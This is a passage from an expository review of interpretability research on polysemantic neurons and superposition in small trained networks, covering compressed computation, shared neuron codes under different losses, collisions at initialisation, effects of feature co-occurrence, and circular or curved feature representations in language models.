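| A = 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 0 |
| B = −1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | ¼, 1 | ¼, 1 |

The unequal weights concentrate almost all the interference in one place, where a single inhibiting connection can cancel it. But when A and B both equal 1, the inhibition makes the output for B 0 instead of 1, even if another neuron handles B's positive side correctly. This error matters little if the features rarely occur together. The researchers found two such circuits in the network they examined, along with a few weights they could not fully explain.

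The absolute-value model shows that training can produce shared circuits, but it does not show how much this sharing improves performance. Elhage and colleagues warn against comparing losses at different levels of sparsity, because changing the sparsity changes the task. Measuring the improvement requires a fixed task and a good estimate of how well a network could perform on it without sharing.

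### A loss that looked too good

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. To test their method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, they used a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. The network had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 features, each active with probability 0.01 and with values between −1 and 1. For each feature x, it had to output x + ReLU(x).

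The architecture imitated a layer of a language model. A fixed matrix E gave each feature a random unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons read from this space and wrote back into it, and a residual connection carried the original vector past them unchanged. The network read out each feature by projecting onto its vector. The residual connection was meant to supply the x in the target, and the neurons were meant to supply ReLU(x).

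A network that doesn't share neurons can compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this naive solution. It also treated all 100 features almost alike, though a lone input of 1 produced about 1.6 rather than 2. Braun and colleagues thought it was computing more functions than it had neurons, and called this compressed computation. They chose a new term because they suspected their network depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, but their experiments didn't settle whether it did.

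### The mixture in the target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the advantage. The 100 random directions are nearly perpendicular, but not exactly. In 1,000 dimensions, two of them typically have an inner product of about 0.03 in size. The residual connection therefore delivers EᵀEx, which contains a little of every other feature, instead of x. To reach the target, the neurons have to make up the difference and produce

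ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE.

The matrix M has zeros on its diagonal and small numbers elsewhere, so the neurons' task included mixing features linearly, which Braun and colleagues had not intended.

Bhagat and colleagues replaced the original architecture with a plain layer of 50 neurons and put M into the target explicitly, which let them vary M. A naive network has an average squared error of 0.0833 per active feature when M is zero. At low p, networks trained with the original M or a random one had a lower error than this, but networks trained without M did not. The advantage grew with the size of the entries in M, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03, and then shrank.

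To test whether M had only helped training find a good solution that also works without M, the researchers took a network trained with M and continued training it on the clean target. Its loss went straight to the naive level. The directions the neurons read and wrote also lay mostly in the space spanned by the top 50 eigenvectors of M.

A simplified argument suggests why mixing helps. For positive inputs, a layer whose input weights are mostly non-negative, as they were here, is roughly linear. Fifty neurons can then preserve only 50 of the 100 directions in feature space. If M is zero, every lost direction adds the same error, so no choice of directions beats the naive one. With M in the target, losing a direction with eigenvalue λ adds an error of (1 + λ)² instead of 1. About half the eigenvalues are negative, and the network can reduce its error by dropping those directions. For negative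 inputs the target is just Mx, and ignoring it adds an error that grows with the square of M. The reduction is proportional to M, so it outweighs this added error when M is small but not when M is large.

Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs and have no error bars. Bhagat and colleagues also constructed weights by hand from M alone. These weights beat the naive loss over a range of sizes of M, but they didn't match the trained network. The full mechanism is therefore still unknown, although the tests with M set to zero are fairly direct evidence that the lower loss depended on the mixture.

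The researchers misread the loss even though they knew the network's features, having chosen them themselves. The loss was below 0.0833, the estimated minimum for a network without shared neurons, but that estimate applied to a target without the mixing term. They had overlooked this term, which was part of what the network was learning to compute.

### A different loss produces a shared code

Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on both papers, returned to the task in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. This time the network had 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and 100 linear outputs that should equal ReLU(x), with no residual connection or mixing term. Each feature was active with probability 0.02. Training on the usual squared error again produced the naive solution, which computes half the features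 and ignores the other half. When trained on the fourth power of the error instead, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well.

They measured the difference by dividing the standard deviation of the error across features by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the rest all have the same error. It was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. It varied by at most 0.003 across ten random seeds. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times that of the trained network. Giving the ignored features a constant offset reduced this only to 26 times.

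One can calculate roughly why the exponent matters. Suppose that a single feature is active with value 1, that its own output is s, and that some of its signal leaks into the other 99 outputs. A bound in Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, implies that with 100 features, 50 neurons and the same s for every feature, the squared leaks must add up to at least s² on average. The squared error is then at least

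(1 − s)² + s²,

which is never below ½. The naive solution also averages ½, because its error is 1 for half the features and 0 for the others. Sharing can therefore at best equal it on these inputs.

With fourth powers, the naive solution still averages ½. But if a shared solution's leaks are all of the same size, its error is only

(1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99,

which falls to about 0.006 at s = 0.82. Many small leaks count for very little once one raises them to the fourth power. In the trained network, the outputs did undershoot by about this much, with an average slope of 0.81.

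The calculation also predicts that the sharing network should have a squared error about 41% higher than the naive one. Borobia and colleagues trained networks of the same size under both losses and measured a squared error of 0.00119 with the fourth-power loss and 0.00083 with the squared-error loss, a difference of 43%. The shared solution spreads the error more evenly, and whether that is better depends on the loss.

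The same group examined how evenly the networks divided their neurons among the features. They measured this with leverage, which is closely related to capacity and also adds up to the number of neurons. With squared error as the loss, leverage ranged from 0.01 to 0.99 across features. With the fourth power of the error, it ranged only from 0.48 to 0.52. The effect of the loss persisted in networks with up to 400 neurons. But random directions also gave fairly even values, from 0.39 to 0.63, so an even division alone is weak evidence that a network has learned anything.

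### How the shared code works

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found stronger evidence in the weights. The input weights fell into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature had large weights to a set of 5 to 7 neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belonged to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. Every neuron in the layer was therefore polysemantic, and no single neuron was enough to identify a feature.

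The output weights decode these codewords by approximately inverting the input weights. If two features use five neurons each and share one, and only one feature is active, a decoder that averaged over the other's five neurons would register a fifth of the signal. This leakage is small when codewords overlap little. Scaling down all the outputs reduces it further, which is why the network undershoots.

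To test whether the codeword determines the output, the researchers moved activations from one feature's neurons to another's for every pair of features with codewords of the same length. The feature whose neurons received the activations always had the largest output. The choice of neurons therefore mattered more than their exact activation values.

They then simplified the network to its codewords and three numbers: one value for all the large input weights, one for all the small ones, and a scale for the decoder. The simplified network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Random codewords, adjusted to reduce their overlaps, did just as well, at 1.12 times. Which features share a neuron therefore makes almost no difference in this model, provided that no two features share too many neurons. The features on a polysemantic neuron in this model need not have anything in common.

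Some of the trained network's advantage remains unexplained. The large weights are not all equal, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. The researchers also trained a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. This network also spread its error evenly, but they didn't check whether it used the same code.

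*Neural networks learn bloom filters* (Gibson, 2026) describes a similar code in a small network with a different task, which is to report which inputs are active, regardless of their size. The trained network behaves much like a Bloom filter, a data structure that marks each item by switching on several bits, which different items may share. Gibson has only a partial account of the network's mechanism.

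The loss function determined whether neurons were shared in the ReLU task, but this isn't a general rule. The absolute-value network shared neurons under ordinary squared error. It has a ReLU on its outputs, which can remove negative leaks, so the bound for linear outputs doesn't apply. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that one has to consider the task, architecture and loss together. Counting features and neurons is therefore not enough to predict whether a large model's neurons will be polysemantic, because two networks with the same features, data and number of neurons can differ completely in this respect.

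### Computing needs more width than storing

A layer can store far more features than it can compute. If only a few of N features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to log N is enough to store which ones. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing N features requires at least on the order of √(N log N) neurons for certain families of tasks. In one such family, each output is the logical AND of two inputs, and the network's weights determine which inputs are paired.

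The proof counts how much information the weights must contain. Specifying an arbitrary ordered list of N pairs takes on the order of N log N bits. A network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least of order N log N. Ignoring constant factors, a network needs about 4,500 neurons to compute a million features but only about 20 to store them. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit, with on the order of √N log N neurons.

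The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family. A single task with a regular structure can need far fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a network that makes the AND of every pair of inputs available at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair shows whether both are on. As in the trained ReLU network, each result is spread over many shared neurons.

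This design works with random connections, which complicates the search for shared computation in trained networks. In a toy model that computes pairwise ANDs, *Compressed Computation: Dense Circuits in a Toy Model of the Universal-AND Problem* (2025) found similar output weights when the first layer kept its random initial values and only the rest of the network was trained. An AND readable from a layer may therefore be there by chance, and the network may not use it.

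## Polysemantic neurons when there is room to spare

Most of the networks described so far had fewer neurons or dimensions than features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed how incidental polysemanticity arises even when every feature could have had its own neuron.

### A network with more neurons than it needs

The report *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier account of the same work, changes the ReLU bottleneck in a few ways. The hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are features, so m ≥ n. There are no biases, and every training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The network still computes h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh), but its loss now includes a penalty on the hidden activations:

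Σᵢ [(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁].

Here ‖wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of feature i's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is called an L1 penalty.

Without the L1 penalty, one could rotate the hidden layer freely, as in the bottleneck. The penalty makes the layer's coordinates special, so they count as neurons. For a direction of length 1, the absolute values of the coordinates sum to 1 if it lies along a single neuron and to √m if it is spread evenly over m neurons. The penalty therefore favours putting each feature on one neuron. According to *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity.

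The network reconstructs every input perfectly if each direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive inner product. Giving every feature its own neuron meets these conditions. So does putting two features on one neuron with weights 1 and −1, like the opposite pairs in the bottleneck, because the output ReLU can separate them. Opposite features cancelled in the bottleneck when both were present, but that never happens here. Both arrangements have exactly the same loss, including the penalty, so the loss doesn't favor either one during training.

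### How one neuron keeps two features

Training starts from random weights of typical size 1/√m. Leaving out constant factors, gradient descent changes wᵢ at the rate

(1 − |wᵢ|²)wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ).

The first term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size until the direction reaches length 1. The last term pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength. If one ignores the middle term for now, a weight grows only if its absolute value is above

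θ = λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²).

Suppose λ is 0.05 and a feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.52 on two neurons. The threshold is then about 0.56, so the larger weight grows and the smaller one shrinks. The threshold also rises as the direction approaches length 1, which eliminates weights until only one is left. The number of remaining weights falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is training time. The neuron with the largest weight at the start is the most likely to end up with the feature.

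The middle term is interference, which is weak at first because random directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular. It starts to matter when two features have their largest weights on the same neuron and their other weights have fallen to zero. Their inner product is then the product of their weights on that neuron.

If the weights have opposite signs, their product is negative and the ReLU sets the interference to zero. Nothing then pushes the features apart, so the neuron keeps representing both. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a benign collision. If the weights have the same sign, interference pushes both toward zero, the smaller one more strongly, and the neuron stops representing at least one of the features. The paper calls this a malign collision. Its proof of how features concentrate on single neurons depends on ignoring interference, and its account of the collisions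 is informal.

### Counting the collisions

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Any neuron is equally likely to have a feature's largest starting weight, so two given features start on the same neuron with probability 1/m. Their weights have opposite signs half the time. The expected number of benign collisions is therefore

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m.

For 256 features this gives:

| Neurons | Neurons per feature | Pairs that start on the same neuron | Pairs with opposite signs |
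|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 65,536 | 256 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In networks trained with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of neurons, as predicted. The predicted factor of ¼ was also fairly accurate.

The formula counts pairs of features, so it should overestimate the number of polysemantic neurons when three or more features start on the same neuron. With 256 neurons, only about 40 would start with features of both signs, compared with 64 in the formula. Features displaced by a malign collision may make up some of the difference if they move to a neuron that already represents another feature.

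The number of these collisions falls slowly as neurons are added. A layer with 256 features needs more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a related result for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. If a sparse autoencoder has at least n² randomly initialized units for n features, then with high probability each feature has a unit that starts out strongly aligned with it and much less aligned with any other feature.

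But these collisions involve few neurons. With 1,024 neurons, about 240 end up in use, and 16 of those carry two features. If most neurons in a layer with this much room were polysemantic, these collisions could not be the main reason.

Two other simplifications make it hard to apply the count to large models. Few large models are trained with an L1 penalty. Their neurons also usually have an activation function that removes most negative values, so two features can't share a neuron by taking opposite signs. The researchers suggest that context could separate the features instead, if they never occur in the same context and the network can detect the current context.

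### What happens when features occur together

A reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on the training data, because features that never occur together can share a neuron without penalty. The reader expected far fewer polysemantic neurons, and perhaps none after enough training, if each feature were present independently with some reasonable probability. Victor, who had proposed the project, replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, so he expected the same dynamics to dominate most of the time. He agreed that someone should test this, since the model had no setting for how often features occur together.

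The objection is correct about the best solution. An opposite pair of independent on-off features adds 2p² to the expected loss, as in the bottleneck, while separate neurons add no error. So with spare neurons and a weak penalty, a network without collisions is better at any p above zero.

Training might not reach a solution without collisions. Suppose a collision has already formed and one of the two features acquires a small weight δ on an unused neuron. When both features are present, they no longer cancel completely, which lowers the expected error by at most about 2p²δ². But the activation penalty rises by about λpδ, so the total loss falls only if δ is larger than about λ/(2p), which is 0.1 for λ = 0.01 and p = 0.05. Gradient descent pushes smaller weights back to zero, so a collision might survive even though it is no longer optimal. This calculation doesn't refute the reader's prediction,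 because co-occurrence could still prevent collisions before the weights have settled.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when mixed neurons are optimal in a network with spare neurons. The network must reconstruct its input variables perfectly with a linear decoder, its activations can't be negative, and it minimizes the squares of its activations and weights. Take two on-off features that are each present with probability p below ¼, and let q be the probability that both are present. A neuron that computes their sum has an average squared activation of 2p + 2q, while two separate neurons have a total of 2p. By their theorem, the two arrangements are equally good if the features never coincide, and separate neurons are strictly better if they sometimes do.

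The theorem also covers variables with many possible values. For these, mixing can be the best solution even when there are plenty of neurons. Roughly, this happens when the variables don't reach their extreme values at the same time. In one example, removing a single data point changed the optimal neurons from separate to mixed.

The same tendency appeared in a nonlinear network that was given images with one lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it was within that region. When these two variables were independent, the hidden neurons specialised in one or the other. The neurons became increasingly mixed as Dorrell and colleagues removed combinations of extreme values from the data, but not when they removed the combinations along the diagonal. Mixing despite spare neurons can therefore result from the data as well as from an unlucky initialisation.

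In sparse autoencoders, co-occurrence can have the opposite effect. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes mixed units to features that often occur together, whether or not they are correlated. These networks must reconstruct their input accurately while limiting their activity, and representing two features with one unit can reduce activity if both are often present. Predicting the effect of co-occurrence therefore requires knowing what the network's loss penalizes.

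### The same loss with very different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, had already trained networks with spare neurons on features that do occur together. Their data had 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so about eight were present at once. A fixed random matrix compressed these into 64 numbers. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons had to recover all 512 values from those numbers. The hidden layer usually had 1,024 neurons, two for each feature.

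They presented each feature alone and divided a neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They generally counted a neuron as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, had a large effect on how many neurons were monosemantic. At the highest rate in this comparison, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. The losses were almost identical across learning rates, and the researchers could not work out how the most polysemantic networks solved the task.

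The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which stop a neuron from responding to weak interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all biases near −1. At first no neurons fired, so they let the biases drift back towards zero until some did and learning began. They turned this drift off for the second half of training. With this method, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, and the loss was about the same or slightly lower. The method also worked when some features were much rarer than others.

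An L1 penalty on the activations had a similar effect, but the negative starting biases gave a lower loss for a comparable number of monosemantic neurons. In the work on collisions, the same kind of penalty helps to make neurons polysemantic. Both results are possible because the penalty concentrates each feature on few neurons. This breaks up codes in which every neuron responds to most features, but it can also leave two features on the same neuron.

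Even the most monosemantic networks had some neurons that responded to many features. Networks with 64 input dimensions had 65 such neurons, those with 32 had 33, and those with 128 had 130. Together, these neurons computed an almost linear function that slightly raised the output for each feature. A linear function of 64 inputs needs no more than about 64 neurons, which explains the size of the group except for the one or two extra. These neurons are polysemantic because of what they compute, and a different starting point would not obviously remove them.

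Adding neurons lowered the loss until there was about one per feature. Beyond that, extra neurons mostly increased the number of monosemantic ones. Jermyn and colleagues compared networks with and without negative starting biases at each size. The more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons and a slightly lower loss with more than 512. The researchers tentatively concluded that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. But their networks trained at a low learning rate show that neurons can remain polysemantic even when there are enough of them.

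Extra neurons also require more computation. The researchers tried to reduce this by removing connections at random, but doing so raised the loss so much that smaller, fully connected networks did better with the same amount of computation.

On a second task, in which the networks had to output absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had a clearly lower loss. A negative starting bias no longer worked reliably unless combined with either a high learning rate or a slower drift of the biases.

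These experiments weaken the idea that co-occurrence would automatically remove polysemantic neurons, because features often coincided and some networks with spare neurons remained polysemantic. They don't test the reader's prediction directly, since neurons that respond to most of 512 features are very different from neurons that carry two features with opposite signs, and these networks had no activation penalty in the learning-rate comparison. More frequent co-occurrence also reduced the number of monosemantic neurons, which began to disappear at about 16 active features per input and were almost all gone at 128.

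### Widening, reseeding and retraining

A shortage of room, a collision at initialization and a rotation of the axes lead to different predictions about what happens when one changes the network:

| Cause | Wider layer, same features | New random seed | Retraining to separate the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of room | Sharing becomes unnecessary at one neuron per feature | Similar amount of sharing | Loss rises |
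| Collision at initialization | Number of shared neurons falls as n²/4m | Similar number, different features | Loss stays the same or falls |
| Rotated axes | No change expected from width alone | Different mixtures | Loss stays the same |

With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, for example, no neurons should be shared because of a shortage, about 16 should have collisions, and a rotation could leave any number mixed. But this assumes that widening a layer doesn't change which features it represents. When Guo and colleagues widened their bottleneck, it began to represent features it had dropped. A wider layer may therefore still be crowded, so polysemantic neurons that survive widening are only weak evidence against a shortage.

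Retraining a network with a new random seed is most informative about which features share a neuron. In the model with collisions, which has 1,024 neurons, two given features share a neuron in only about one run in 2,000. A shortage of neurons can produce a more regular pattern. When Elhage and colleagues gave ten very sparse features to five neurons, the best network used a different pair of neurons for each feature. Five neurons form ten pairs, so every neuron responded to four features. Another seed could change which four features each neuron responded to without changing this pattern.

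If the features are all alike, which ones share a neuron is arbitrary even when neurons are scarce, so we learn little about whether there is a shortage when the pairs change between seeds. Features that differ in importance make the comparison more informative, because the less important ones shared first in the bottleneck, whereas the collision count treats all features equally. Even a pair that shares a neuron under every seed need not indicate a shortage. The mixing that Dorrell and colleagues describe depends on the data, so it should also recur across seeds, and it should persist in a wider network.

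Retraining can test whether a network needs its polysemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues could make networks more monosemantic without raising the loss when neurons were plentiful, a result that is hard to explain by a shortage of neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes, but does not try, a more local test. The test is to duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. If the noise determines which copy represents each feature, both features may well end up in the same copy. Because the test adds a neuron, a successful split could also mean that the network had previously been short of room.

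In a controlled model, we can avoid much of this guesswork by measuring the directions of the features. Rotated features are perpendicular, and each has a capacity of 1, as Scherlis and colleagues define it. Colliding features point in opposite directions and have a capacity of ½ each, even though many of the layer's dimensions remain unused. With 256 features, 1,024 neurons and 16 collisions, the capacities add up to 240. When dimensions are scarce, they add up to nearly the full number of dimensions.

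The colliding pairs meet Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition, because their directions overlap and a decoder can recover both features. But Elhage and colleagues require a layer to represent more features than it has dimensions, and this layer doesn't. Shi and colleagues point out that a collection of neuron labels doesn't establish the number of features or the angles between them.

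Labels can also make related features seem unrelated. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that a neuron in a language model may seem to respond to several concepts when it is responding to a single word form that they share. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible sources of mixed neurons, including features that a network represents nonlinearly.

A neuron's activation, before any activation function, can be 1 for a cat and −1 for a car for different reasons. A bottleneck with too few dimensions may store the two features as opposites. In a layer with a thousand spare neurons, both features may have happened to start on the same neuron. The same neuron, scaled by 0.71, also appears in the rotated pair of cat and car features, where a second neuron keeps the two features perpendicular. Apart from that scaling, the neuron's responses are the same in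 all three cases, and the differences are in the rest of the layer. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the full set of trained weights is enough to identify an accidental collision, or whether one would also need to know what happened during training.

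## The assumptions built into controlled models

Some small networks have more features than dimensions, so features have to share neurons, which makes the neurons polysemantic. Large networks also have polysemantic neurons and a lot to represent. Elhage and colleagues point out that a language model might benefit from a feature for every person ever mentioned in writing. Large models do store information about fairly obscure people, presumably more of them than the models have neurons. Their neurons may be polysemantic for the same reason, but these similarities don't establish that.

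This conclusion only follows if the small networks resemble the large ones in the ways that matter. The usual bottleneck experiments make at least five assumptions:

1. Features occur independently of each other.
2. Each feature is a single direction with a strength.
3. Features are rare, and all about equally rare.
4. Training rewards the network for recovering every feature separately.
5. One layer, often from the best of many training runs, resembles what training usually produces.

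An assumption can be false without spoiling the conclusion, so what matters is how the results change when researchers relax it.

### Features that occur together

Features in real data are not independent. A photograph that contains fur probably also contains ears and eyes. For the two on-off features from the bottleneck, storing them as opposites gives an expected error of 2q, where q is the probability that both are present. Dropping one gives an expected error of p, the probability that each is present. Storing them as opposites therefore causes no error if the two never occur together, but twice as much error as dropping one if they always do, because q then equals p.

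Elhage and colleagues tested this by grouping features into bundles. In a correlated bundle, the features are all active or all inactive together, but their values when active are independent. In an anticorrelated bundle, at most one feature is active at a time. They gave networks with two hidden dimensions two bundles of two features each. The networks represented the features of a correlated bundle at right angles, so that each feature overlapped only with features from the other bundle. The networks represented the features of an anticorrelated bundle in opposite directions.

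A larger network represented two bundles of ten correlated features in only ten dimensions. Each bundle had its own set of nearly perpendicular directions, and both sets spanned the same space. Someone who studied this network only on inputs from one bundle would find almost no superposition. The researchers therefore suggest that principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, might be enough on a narrow enough range of inputs, but they don't think it would be enough for claims about how a model behaves in general.

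With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the networks gave the members of each pair adjacent directions, so the six directions formed a hexagon. As the pairs became more common (higher p), the two directions within a pair merged in more of the pairs: none below about p = 0.05, one between 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three above about 0.25.

When a network merges two features, it stores only their sum, so it represents one feature where the experimenter's list has two. This is a sensible use of one dimension. If the two features are always active together, with independent values between 0 and 1, storing their sum leaves one eighth of their total squared size unexplained, while storing only one of them leaves half.

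These bundles are artificial, but Prieto and colleagues took their correlations from Wikipedia. Their features are 10,000 common words, each set to 1 if the word appears in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and 0 otherwise. The network is the usual ReLU bottleneck. The features are still known, but they occur together as often as the words do in real text.

With such data, overlap can be useful. Suppose that two on-off features always occur together and both have the direction 1/√2 in a single dimension. Reading the first feature gives ½f₁ + ½f₂, which is correct because f₂ always equals f₁. Half of the answer comes from interference. More generally, if the data vary in only m directions, a linear network with m dimensions can reconstruct everything exactly. The interference on feature i is then

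(1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ,

which is precisely what the feature's own direction fails to supply. Prieto and colleagues call features linearly superposed if their directions overlap and a linear decoder can still recover them. The linear bottleneck in the earlier experiments gained nothing from overlap because its features were independent.

The linear solution also needs smaller weights. To filter out interference with a ReLU, each represented feature needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. In the linear solution, they add up to m, the number of hidden dimensions. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, therefore favours the linear solution, as does a very narrow layer. In a network with 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared with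 weight decay.

A smaller experiment shows the change from one solution to the other. It used twelve features whose correlations ran in a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the feature directions in a circle too. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the experiments with independent features. With twelve, every feature had its own dimension.

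Both mechanisms can act on the same feature. When "Beatles" was the only word present, the network hardly recovered it. In real passages, it recovered the word with an R² above 0.5, because related words such as the band members' surnames provided evidence for it. The context helped in 81% of the passages that contained the word. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive.

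Language models also have clusters of related features, which the experiments with independent features don't predict. Correlations therefore change which features share neurons, but don't eliminate sharing. A neuron shared by "December" and "Christmas" would tend to have a recognisable theme, and few people would call it polysemantic. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is more like the anticorrelated case, where sharing causes almost no interference.

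Correlations strongly influence which features share a neuron, so different networks may well produce the same mixtures. Elhage and colleagues therefore doubt that comparing networks would be enough to identify polysemantic neurons.

### Circles and curves

In the bottleneck, every feature is one number along one direction because the experimenter designed it that way. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features in language models that need more than one dimension. To avoid counting every plane that happens to contain two features, they called a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would fail this test if the two varied independently.

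Their search used sparse autoencoders. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The days and months did the same in Mistral 7B.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

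A circle may consist of several correlated one-dimensional features rather than one two-dimensional feature. In Prieto and colleagues' network, the twelve months were built as twelve separate on-off features, yet their directions formed a circle. January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and the network's weights reflected this. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although none of their directions were perpendicular. The circles in language models could arise in the same way.

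Ivanov and colleagues similarly distinguish features that share dimensions because room is limited from features that share them because the concepts are related. In their illustration, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" are opposites on a third axis. But the bottleneck model can also arrange five unrelated features as a triangle and a pair, so we can't tell from the shape why the features share dimensions.

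If the weekday circle is one continuous feature, the points between two days should be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" on a given day moved the activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reached a different conclusion, mainly from experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations of the seven days and moved an early layer's activation around it in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day's average and quickly in between. Time of day shifted the activations by at most about 6 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart.

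The model also completed sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by more than an hour. When a sentence named both Monday and Tuesday as possible, the activation stayed near one of the days and moved towards the centre of the ring instead of into the gap between them.

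These results favour seven separate states over a continuous circle, at least for weekdays. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't fully understand why models are less sensitive to changes in some regions than in others. Weekdays are also discrete themselves, so one would expect them to look discrete more readily than colours would. The earlier interventions are still good evidence that models use the plane in which the days lie, but they can't show whether the circle is continuous, because the model's answer is always one of seven words.

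Curved representations of quantities are a harder case for the assumption of single directions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line. It represents this count along a curve, but a linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of activations, still reached an R² of 0.985. That result alone would suggest a single direction whose strength grows with each character.

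The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The researchers think the curve is a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would be wasteful, and placing the counts along a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart. When they replaced the average activation for one count with that for another, within these six dimensions only, the model broke the line in a different place.

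Ordinary features can also describe the curve. A sparse dictionary trained on the model contains ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. Usually two are active at once, and interpolating between them reproduces the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues regard the curve and the ten features as two descriptions of one object.

The choice of description strongly affects any estimate of superposition. If each of the 150 counts is a feature, the model stores 25 features per dimension, ten times as many as the pentagon. If the count is one curved feature, these six dimensions contain no superposition.

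Even the shape of the curve depends on the range of counts measured. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that a helix fits the character counts in another model fairly well from 20 to 150 characters (R² = 0.69), but poorly when the range extends to 300 (R² = 0.18). Fine-tuning the model to follow an ideal helix raised the R² on the shorter range to 0.93, but that model still placed line breaks less accurately than one fine-tuned on the task itself, which had an R² of only 0.73.

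The superposition hypothesis can still hold if some features need several dimensions. Engels and colleagues propose a version in which features occupy small subspaces that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Each of these features can still be written as a sum of one-dimensional features, but those one-dimensional features are not independent.

A model could in principle represent features without using directions. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of a neuron whose small activations mean "cat" and whose large ones mean "dog". Elhage and colleagues doubt that such codes are widespread, because a model would have to decode them before computing with them, and they are probably hard to learn.

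### Rare and common features

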